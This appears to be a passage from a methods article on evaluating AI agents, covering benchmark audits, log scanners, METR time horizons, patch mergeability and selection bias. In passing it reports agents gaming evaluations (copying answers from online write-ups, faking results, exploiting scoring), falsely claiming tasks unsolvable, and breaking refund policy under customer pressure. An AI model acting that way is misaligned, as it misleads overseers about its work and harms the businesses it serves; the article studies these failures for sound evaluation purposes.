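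The result is more credible than the 5% screen alone would make it, partly because the procedure looks for unusual failures by stronger agents. These are a better clue to a faulty task than low scores are. A task that is merely hard should trouble weaker agents at least as much, but an answer key that requires breaking the policy penalises the agents that follow it.

The manual check also removed false alarms. The researchers rejected 12 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 9 of the 33 that Sonnet 4.5 flagged. But they added no tasks to the final list that both models had missed, so the check did little to correct a search that ignored successful runs.

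Reading logs can reveal inflated scores if the reader is looking for them. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online write-ups, or "reproduced" a scientific figure by reading a text file instead of running the code. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. An evaluator could add both checks to the screen before dropping any tasks.

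### A separate audit of the same tasks

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already audited the benchmark at Amazon in *SABER*, reviewing every task by hand and correcting the answers to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis, so the agreement between the two groups is informative. Both groups flagged the same 20 tasks and accepted the same 21, so they agreed on 41 of the 50. If they had each flagged that many tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25.

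The benchmark's maintainers also released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated, according to *Τ bench*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru.

Because Cuadron and colleagues reviewed all the tasks, they could find both wrongful passes and wrongful failures. For three tasks, the correct answer in the original key was to take no action, but they thought the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight. An agent that did nothing would have left the database in the expected state and passed. Under other keys, agents failed for acceptable choices, such as adding free bags to a booking.

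They also repaired the tasks instead of removing them, and ran three models on both versions. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

Repairing faulty tasks provides evidence of how the agents do on sound versions of them, whereas excluding the tasks would leave that unknown. Here, all three models did better once the tasks were fixed. The faults had also affected the models unequally, and GPT-5 moved from last place to first after the repair.

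Some of the increase may have come from making the test easier. Cuadron and colleagues added detail to 31 of the 50 customer instructions, which they considered too vague, and accepted more than one outcome for several tasks.

Some corrections are also open to dispute. In one task, the customer claims that someone on the phone has already approved a cancellation. The original key contains no cancellation, but the corrected one does, because Cuadron and colleagues took the policy to mean that the agent should verify the booking and then cancel it. An auditor who saw the claim as an attempt to get the agent to break a rule would have kept the original key.

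#### Findings that depended on the faulty tasks

The audit was part of a study of SABER, a safeguard for agents. Before any action that changes the database, SABER reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm. It also trims the conversation history. SABER's benefit grew on the corrected tasks for some models and shrank for others, although Cuadron and colleagues write that it was consistently larger. SABER raised Qwen3-Thinking's airline score by 14.0 points on the original tasks and 19.7 on the corrected ones. For GPT-5, the gain fell from 17.3 points to 3.1. On τ-bench's retail tasks, a gain of 5.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4 became a loss of 1.3.

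SABER's design came from another analysis of logs. Cuadron and colleagues compared each run with the reference solution and counted the extra or missing actions, separating "mutating" actions, which change the database, from others, such as searches. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing mutating action was associated with a drop of 87% to 96% in the odds of success, depending on the model. For other actions, the drop was 4% to 19%.

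Much of this difference follows from how τ-bench grades runs. Because the grade depends on the final state of the database, an extra cancellation almost guarantees a failure, while an extra search leaves the database unchanged. The analysis also used the original tasks, including those whose answer keys Cuadron and colleagues considered wrong. The result is a good reason to check mutating actions carefully, but weak evidence about why agents make mistakes.

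### How one exclusion affects other claims

Rabanser and colleagues used the audit by Cuadron and colleagues to choose the 26 airline tasks in their reliability study, and they also compared those tasks with the full set. Two of Princeton's leaderboard pages, *τ-bench (airline, original)* and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, list results for 13 agents on each set. The averages are:

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
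|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The exclusion makes the agents look much more capable and better calibrated, but no more consistent or robust. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that consistency and robustness did not improve reliably across agents.

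The consistency result makes sense given how these pages calculate it. The scores match the study's earlier formula, which measures the share of tasks on which every run ended the same way. A wrong answer key can make an agent fail a task every time, which the formula counts as perfect consistency. Ambiguous instructions tend to produce mixed results, so removing both kinds of task can leave the average unchanged.

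Rabanser and colleagues expected calibration to improve, because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it has solved the task and is sure of it. But dropping hard, sound tasks would also make overconfident agents look better calibrated, by moving their accuracy closer to their stated confidence. Discrimination barely changed, so the agents' better calibration on the clean tasks is little evidence that they can tell which tasks they will fail.

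An evaluator should report every claim on the same set of tasks, or on both sets. Otherwise they could report accuracy on the clean tasks and consistency on whichever set made the agent look better.

### A measure devised afterwards

τ-bench's grades do not show whether an agent gave in to a customer who argued, but the logs do. Of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept, 13 instruct the simulated customer to push for something that the policy forbids. A language model read the runs on those tasks and looked for inappropriate credits, refunds and upgrades. It counted a case only if a clear rule forbade the request, the customer tried to persuade the agent, and the agent then broke the rule to satisfy the customer. Breaking a rule without such pressure did not count.

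Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some agents with good scores would probably fail badly with customers who try to manipulate them.

A few logged runs that people have read and confirmed are enough to show that agents sometimes give in, no matter when someone thought to look. Kirgis and colleagues similarly say that safety analyses in general may need only a small number of confirmed incidents. For rare events such as a deleted database, they advise analysts to focus on not missing any.

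The fourfold difference needs stronger evidence. Each agent had only 65 runs, five on each of 13 tasks. If one agent had given in three times and the other 12 times, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.2 to 13.5, even if all the runs were independent. Kirgis and colleagues also chose this pair, out of 78 possible pairs among the 13 agents, to illustrate a striking difference. They do not say how often people agreed with the model's persuasion labels.

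The measure also left out the tasks excluded earlier. Nine of them had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, and several of those nine involved cancellations that the policy forbids. The persuasion labels depend on the policy, not the answer key, so a wrong key was no reason to exclude a task in which the customer applied pressure. Including those tasks might have strengthened or weakened the difference.

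The ranking is therefore a hypothesis, which an evaluator could test by setting the rubric in advance and running both agents on new tasks with persistent customers. Predicting results in a real business would also require evidence from real customers, who may argue differently from a language model following instructions.

### Building a scanner for refusals

Analysts often use scanners for this kind of work. A scanner is an automated check, often a language model with a rubric, that labels behaviour in logs. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for building and using one, with examples from Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges on which refusals partly explained a model's low score. At each step, the analyst makes choices that the results could influence.

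| Step | What they did | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Set out to find anything that made the results invalid | How hard to look, given the score |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Removed empty and incomplete runs | What counts as incomplete |
| 3. Explore | Read low-scoring runs and searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" | Which runs to read |
| 4. Refine the question | Focused on whether refusals had caused failures | Which possible cause to pursue |
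| 5. Develop a scanner | Had a language model sort whole runs into four categories | Model, categories, wording, and whether to judge runs or single messages |
| 6. Validate | Compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's | Who labels, how many runs, and how much agreement is enough |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model | Which comparisons to report |

The word search found some refusals but missed others, because models phrased them in many ways. The four categories were no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so), and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the log, so the researchers rewrote its instructions.

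To validate the scanner, one researcher labelled 400 runs. The scanner's category matched the researcher's in 99.0% of them. For detecting whether a run contained a refusal, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner but attribute these scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model the scores describe.

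#### Revising the rubric after validation

While reviewing the validation results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned a challenge and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They widened "indirect refusal" to include giving up and claiming that the challenge was unsolvable. They then reran the scanner and checked it against the same validation set. They report that the new rubric separated the categories better, but give no score for the second run.

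Revising a rubric is sensible, though Dubois and colleagues warn against fitting it too closely to particular cases. Once an analyst has used a sample to revise the rubric, that sample no longer gives an independent estimate of the scanner's accuracy. Suppose an analyst tries five versions of a rubric, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 100 labelled runs. Chance alone moves each result by about three points. If the versions err independently, the highest of the five scores will be about 93.5% on average, even though no version is better than the others. To measure the final version, the analyst needs labelled runs that are new or were held back from the start.

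This kind of inflation was probably small for the refusal scanner, which already had a nearly perfect score. The change in definition matters more. A model that calls a challenge unsolvable may be unwilling to continue, or it may have no idea how to solve it. The first rubric left such runs open to interpretation, while the second counts them as refusals. This change moves failures from "can't" to "won't", the distinction the researchers were investigating. Both definitions are defensible, so the fairest report would give the number of refusals under each.

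Even a perfect count of refusals would not show how many challenges the model would have solved if it had not refused. Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts to compare how common a behaviour is in successful and failed runs, and to avoid causal claims without an experiment. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the model again on the tasks it refused, which would come closer to an answer.

#### Rare behaviour

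A scanner can also do well in validation but badly on the full set of logs. Both groups advise analysts to include enough examples of every category in the validation sample, which usually makes rare behaviour more common there than in the logs.

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of forbidden refunds and wrongly flags 2% of other runs. In a validation sample where half the runs contain a forbidden refund, 98% of its flags are correct. The online shop's logs contain six forbidden refunds in 200 runs, so the scanner would correctly flag about 5.7 runs and wrongly flag about 3.9. Only 59% of its flags would be correct. The analyst should either read every flagged run or recalculate the share of correct flags for the rate at which the behaviour occurs in the logs.

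### When a model grades the logs

A scanner that uses a language model is itself an AI system that needs evaluating. Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that each evaluator would then need its own evaluation, with no obvious place to stop. Having a leading model read very long logs several times can also be expensive, and the money might be better spent on more runs or tasks.

They reply that log analysis can be useful without being perfect. Looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still analyse logs competently. On cost, they again answer that reading logs is cheaper than new runs.

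The researchers' results support using models to find possibly faulty tasks for people to check, but not to make the final decision. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty, but this figure may overstate how well it did because the researchers checked the tasks after the models had flagged some. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human labellers not see the scanner's output. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed about ten of the 50 tasks. Following GPT-5 alone would have left 15 tasks in the benchmark, and following Sonnet 4.5 alone would have left 17.

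Having a model label the same output several times does not show whether its labels are right. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of model, rubric, unit of analysis and statistics creates a garden of forking paths, where different choices can lead to different conclusions. They analysed one long run in which an AI agent researched and wrote a machine-learning paper. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and the five labels matched for about 82% of the outputs. Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising".

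The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the scanner may have missed them because it could give each output only one main label. If the scanner misses something in the same way every time, its repeated labels will agree perfectly. Pilditch and colleagues therefore call their analysis descriptive rather than confirmatory, and say that validating the labels would require experts to label the outputs independently.

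Another approach is to give the model less to decide. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) scored 119 existing runs on how well agents handled evidence during research. A language model picked out quotations from the logs and answered narrow questions about them three times each, and the majority answer was used. A program discarded any quotation that did not appear word for word in the log, and fixed rules turned the answers into scores from 0 to 1. Scoring the runs again changed a score by a median of 0.04 with the same judge model and 0.08 with a different one.

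These checks stop the judge from inventing evidence, but it can still misinterpret a real quotation. The scores also depend on what the logs contain. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for use of experiments and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. Shi and colleagues caution that a model whose log omits its reasoning scores low on this measure, because the judge cannot tell which question an experiment was meant to answer.

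## Changing the metric or the pass mark on outputs already collected

An evaluator can change a finding without reading the logs again, either by moving the pass mark for the existing grades or by grading the same outputs with a new rule.

### One curve, many time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes a widely shared chart of growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project consider it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind the chart, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

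METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

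log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The left side is the log odds of success, a is the log odds on a one-minute task, and b is how far the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the log odds are 0, so log₂(t) = a / b. For any other pass mark q:

log₂(t) = (a − log(q / (1 − q))) / b

Suppose an agent has a = 4.14 and b = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^6.9 minutes, or about two hours. For an 80% success rate, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural log of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long.

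| Pass mark | Log odds | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 36 seconds |

All four horizons come from the same runs and the same curve, so a company could correctly advertise a two-hour agent and a critic could correctly call the same agent a 24-minute one.

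Real agents show a similar gap. In *tdko's Shortform*, forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio is about 5.5, which corresponds to a slope of 0.56.

#### When the pass mark changes the ranking

If every agent's curve had the same slope, moving the pass mark would divide all the horizons by the same number, leaving the ranking and the growth rate unchanged. METR's original method fits a separate slope for each agent, so the curves can cross and the ranking can change with the pass mark.

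| | 50% horizon | Slope | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 120 minutes | 0.5 | 18 minutes |
| Agent E | 90 minutes | 0.8 | 27 minutes |

Agent D leads at 50%, but agent E leads at any pass mark above about 63%. The leader also depended on the pass mark in mid-2025, before GPT-5. Grok 4 had the longest 50% time horizon (1 hour 50 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3), but o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest 80% time horizon, at 20 minutes.

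Some crossings between systems' fitted curves may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. A single slope for all systems predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than separate slopes did, by 11 of 12 measures. An evaluator who picks a pass mark because it puts a favoured agent first may therefore be relying on a slope that the data barely support.

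#### Why METR uses 50%

METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

Suppose 5% of tasks are broken and impossible to pass, whatever their length. An agent then needs an 84% chance of passing the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, the broken tasks shorten the 80% horizon by 28% but the 50% horizon by only 11%. A 99% horizon would not exist, because no agent could score above 95%.

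These are good reasons for using 50% to track progress, but they do not make 50% an acceptable success rate for users. METR reports both the 50% and 80% horizons and finds that their trends are very similar, so it expects higher pass marks to follow a similar trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a gap of 2.3 doublings means agents reach a given horizon at 80% about eight months after they reach it at 50%. For 99%, the lag would be more than two years, but that estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where the evidence is weakest.

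Even an 80% horizon does not measure how dependable an agent is on a particular task. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures. If a task's length fully determined an agent's chance of success, about 60% would have. For a user who needs the same task done correctly every time, pass^k is a better measure.

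#### The estimates in 2026

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the example. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated, rather than measured, how long those tasks take humans. In May 2026, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

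In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from an updated suite with much longer tasks. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the slope were still 0.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

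Changing the task suite also changes the quantity being estimated. When METR (2026) introduced an earlier version of the suite in January, it acknowledged a slight change in what it was estimating but considered the better tasks worth it. METR also changes some grades after the runs. Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them. This check is sensible, but because it is aimed at false successes, it can only lower the estimated horizon.

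#### What the critics changed

The critics have mostly kept METR's results and changed one assumption at a time.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

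The flat stretch also matters for the choice of pass mark. GPT-5's 50% horizon lies above it, but its 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies inside it. The 80% figure is probably less stable than it looks, because success barely changes with task length in that stretch, so a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on human time, and these scores almost match METR's horizons after rescaling. So METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

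In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) questioned the human completion times, which METR treats as exact and bases on successful attempts. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data therefore support a claim about the rate of growth much better than a claim that a particular model has a ten-hour horizon.

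In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. Faisal reports that Naam's figures for real work at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The pass mark can't explain this gap, because both sides of the comparison use 80%. The tasks differ, and Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to grade them. The METR horizons on the benchmark side are also indirect, because they are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

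Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks that employees assign, an agent would need a 94% chance of success on the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that would shorten the 80% horizon fivefold but the 50% horizon by only a third. A sevenfold or eightfold gap would remain. The choice of 80% makes the comparison more sensitive to impossible tasks, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

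Other critics think METR's pass mark is too strict. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI systems with the people who attempted the same tasks. People also fail, especially on long tasks, so a fixed 50% may demand more of an agent than of a professional. Under this proposal, the horizon is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one:

log₂(t) = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

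This mark is easier to justify but harder to estimate. Suppose the agent's log odds on a one-minute task are 4 and the human's are 2, and the human slope is 0.30 per doubling of task length. If the agent's slope is 0.50, the curves cross after ten doublings, at 17 hours. If its slope is 0.35, they cross after 40 doublings, at about two million years. With equal slopes, they never cross. The comment *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, whose figure is more than 800,000 years, calls the trend in slopes noisy and suggests extrapolating the overall horizon instead. A figure that large shows that the two curves have become nearly parallel and isn't meaningful as a task length.

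### Code that passes the tests

Moving a pass mark leaves each grade alone. Other evaluators have kept an agent's output and replaced the grader.

Coding benchmarks usually use a program to grade outputs. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, an agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and a test suite checks it. Epoch AI reports that the choice of scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent) can change scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Regrading the same patches keeps the model, scaffold and code fixed, so any difference between the two scores comes from the grading.

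METR made such a comparison in August 2025, in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests written by the projects' developers about 38% of the time. METR's researchers then judged whether a maintainer, someone who decides what goes into a project, could merge the code unchanged into the main version, and found none that was ready. Even code that worked had too few tests of its own, poor formatting or other quality problems.

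They also estimated how long the repairs would take. Solutions that passed the tests needed 20 to 30 more minutes of work on average, about a third of the time that an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The same outputs therefore support three descriptions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the code do what the tests check? | About 38% of the time |
| Could a maintainer merge it unchanged? | Never, in this sample |
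| How much work remains when it passes? | About a third |

A company that wants an unsupervised agent needs the second answer. A developer who will edit the code anyway learns more from the third, although reading someone else's code takes time too.

The sample was small. A 38% pass rate on 18 tasks is about seven passing solutions. If none of the seven is mergeable, the true share of passing solutions that are mergeable could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. The study also covered only one agent, and deciding whether code is good enough requires judgement.

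Whitfill and colleagues (2026) studied the question on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They decided whether they would accept each patch and gave a reason for each rejection, such as code that failed to solve the problem, broke something else or was poorly written. The main finding was that maintainers would not merge half of the passing solutions. Kirgis and colleagues cite this as an example of quality that a correctness score leaves out.

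The study's control was a set of 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection does not always mean a patch is unusable. Whitfill and colleagues divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by this figure, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Without the control, an evaluator would conclude that two thirds of that agent's patches were unfit to merge.

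The control has its own margin of error. With 47 patches, the true rate behind the measured 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Dividing an acceptance rate of 34% by those limits gives an adjusted score of between 42% and 62%, so such data don't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

Human developers normally revise their patches after a review, but the agents could not, so Whitfill and colleagues do not present the finding as a fundamental limit on ability. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the result does not give the share for models released since.

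Even after the review, the test scores remain evidence that an agent can produce working code, which is a capability claim, but it is a mistake to use them as evidence that a project could accept the code.

Reviewing only the passing patches would miss any good patch that the tests rejected, and automatic graders do make such errors. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, one of the sources of METR's tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Correcting those errors gave a better answer to the original question, whereas asking maintainers whether they would merge a patch changes the question.

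Evaluators have since begun to test directly whether models' work is acceptable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the top scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

METR's November update also included work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Counting only usable designs would have given zero for both that year and the year before, but a graded scale showed progress. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

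### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The same difference between a graded scale and a yes-or-no mark was central to an earlier dispute about larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. If abilities do appear this suddenly, tests on small models give little warning of what the next large one will do.

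Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric could produce the jump even when the models improved smoothly.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, the answer counts only if every token is right. The chance of that is p multiplied by itself L times:

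exact match = p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three errors from the average answer but raises exact match by only 11 points. Raising it from 80% to 99% removes fewer than two errors, yet exact match rises by 80 points. On a chart of exact match, the second improvement looks like a new ability.

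A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a weak ability can score zero. At 50% accuracy per token, the model gets about one answer in 1,024 completely right, so a test with 200 questions would have an 82% chance of recording no correct answers.

In one test of the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems using token edit distance instead of exact accuracy. Token edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. With this metric, the sudden rise became a gradual improvement. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models did better than chance.

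They then found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. When the researchers rescored existing outputs from the LaMDA family of models with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, the sudden rises disappeared. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

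The BIG-Bench analysis and the rescoring are good evidence that the metric contributed to the reported jumps. A metric chosen to remove a jump also needs scrutiny, because a smooth enough measure can hide a change that matters. Edit distance gives nearly full credit to a sum with one wrong digit, even if that digit turns a $1,000 payment into a $9,000 one.

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, made a related point in reply in 2023. He argued that on many tasks the whole answer has to be right, so people care about exact match. A model that goes from almost never adding correctly to almost always doing so has become useful for addition, even if its token-level scores improved gradually. Wei and colleagues had also reported in the 2022 paper that smoother measures could improve while accuracy was still near chance.

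The two sides were partly answering different questions. Exact match shows when a user can rely on an answer, while accuracy per token is better evidence of whether the model's underlying skill changed abruptly. A steep rise in exact match is still real if accuracy per token improves smoothly, but the smooth trend might let evaluators predict it.

It may not do so in practice, because the formula p^L treats errors as independent, and in a long calculation one early mistake often causes several more. Evaluators also need to know how p will change with scale. Later research supported parts of both positions.

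*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The same pattern appeared with continuous metrics, so a strict pass mark does not fully explain it.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) returned to multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that each step in turning a model's probabilities into an accuracy score weakened the relationship with scale. A large part of the reason was that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones, so it gets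 the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, so it gets the question wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how probability moves among the wrong answers, as well as the probability of the right one.

### Giving partial credit after a missed target

The online shop could make the same kind of argument about its returns agent, which missed the 80% mark with 150 successes in 200 runs. The evaluator could give half credit to each of the 44 runs in which the agent gave up or handed over the customer, since staff can still complete the return. The score would then be (150 + 22) / 200, or 86%.

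The shop set the 80% mark for requests resolved without help, and it has no reason to think 80% is also right for the new score, though partial credit may describe the agent's value better. An agent that immediately handed over every customer would resolve nothing and still score 50%.

The result also depends on the size of the credit. The agent reaches 80% if each of the 44 runs earns at least 0.23 of a success. Half credit would be justified if these conversations saved staff half their usual time, which the shop could measure. If customers had to explain everything again, the right credit would be zero and the score would stay at 75%. The evaluator also has to decide how much to subtract for the six forbidden refunds. With half credit for the 44 runs, subtracting one success per refund would give 83%, and subtracting three would give 77%.

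The shop can use the old runs to find out how much staff time the agent saves, provided it measures the time and applies the same rule to any rival agent. It should report the hours saved and decide how many would justify the cost. The agent still failed the original test of resolving 80% of requests by itself.

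## Trying many versions and reporting one

Evaluators often try many versions of an agent, a prompt or an analysis and report the best result. That result is usually too high, as it was for the best of the five scanner rubrics.

Suppose a company writes ten versions of its agent's instructions and tests each on a different random set of 200 tasks. All ten have a true success rate of 70%. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so one version might score 67% and another 72%. On average, the best of the ten will score 75%.

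If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected lead of the best of m versions, in standard deviations, is

m × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The top score is x when one of the m versions scores x and the other m − 1 score less.

| Versions tried (m) | Expected lead of the best (standard deviations) | Expected best score |
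|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 73.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.0% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 76.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 77.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 78.1% |

The first ten versions add five points to the best score, and the next 90 add only about three. With a pass mark of 75%, a single version would pass about 7% of the time, but at least one of ten would pass about half the time. The winning version would score 70% on average if the company ran it again on new tasks.

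### Correlated versions

Companies normally test all their versions on the same tasks, which reduces the gain from reporting the best score. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score goes up, which doesn't put any version ahead. When the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected gain from picking the best of ten |
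|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 2.2 points |
| 0.95 | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 0 points |

For identical versions that attempt each task once, ρ is b / (b + w), where b is the variation between tasks and w is the variation within them. An agent that always passes the same tasks has a ρ of 1, so ten tries all get the same score. The shared luck can still make all ten scores too high, but picking the best one doesn't add to the error.

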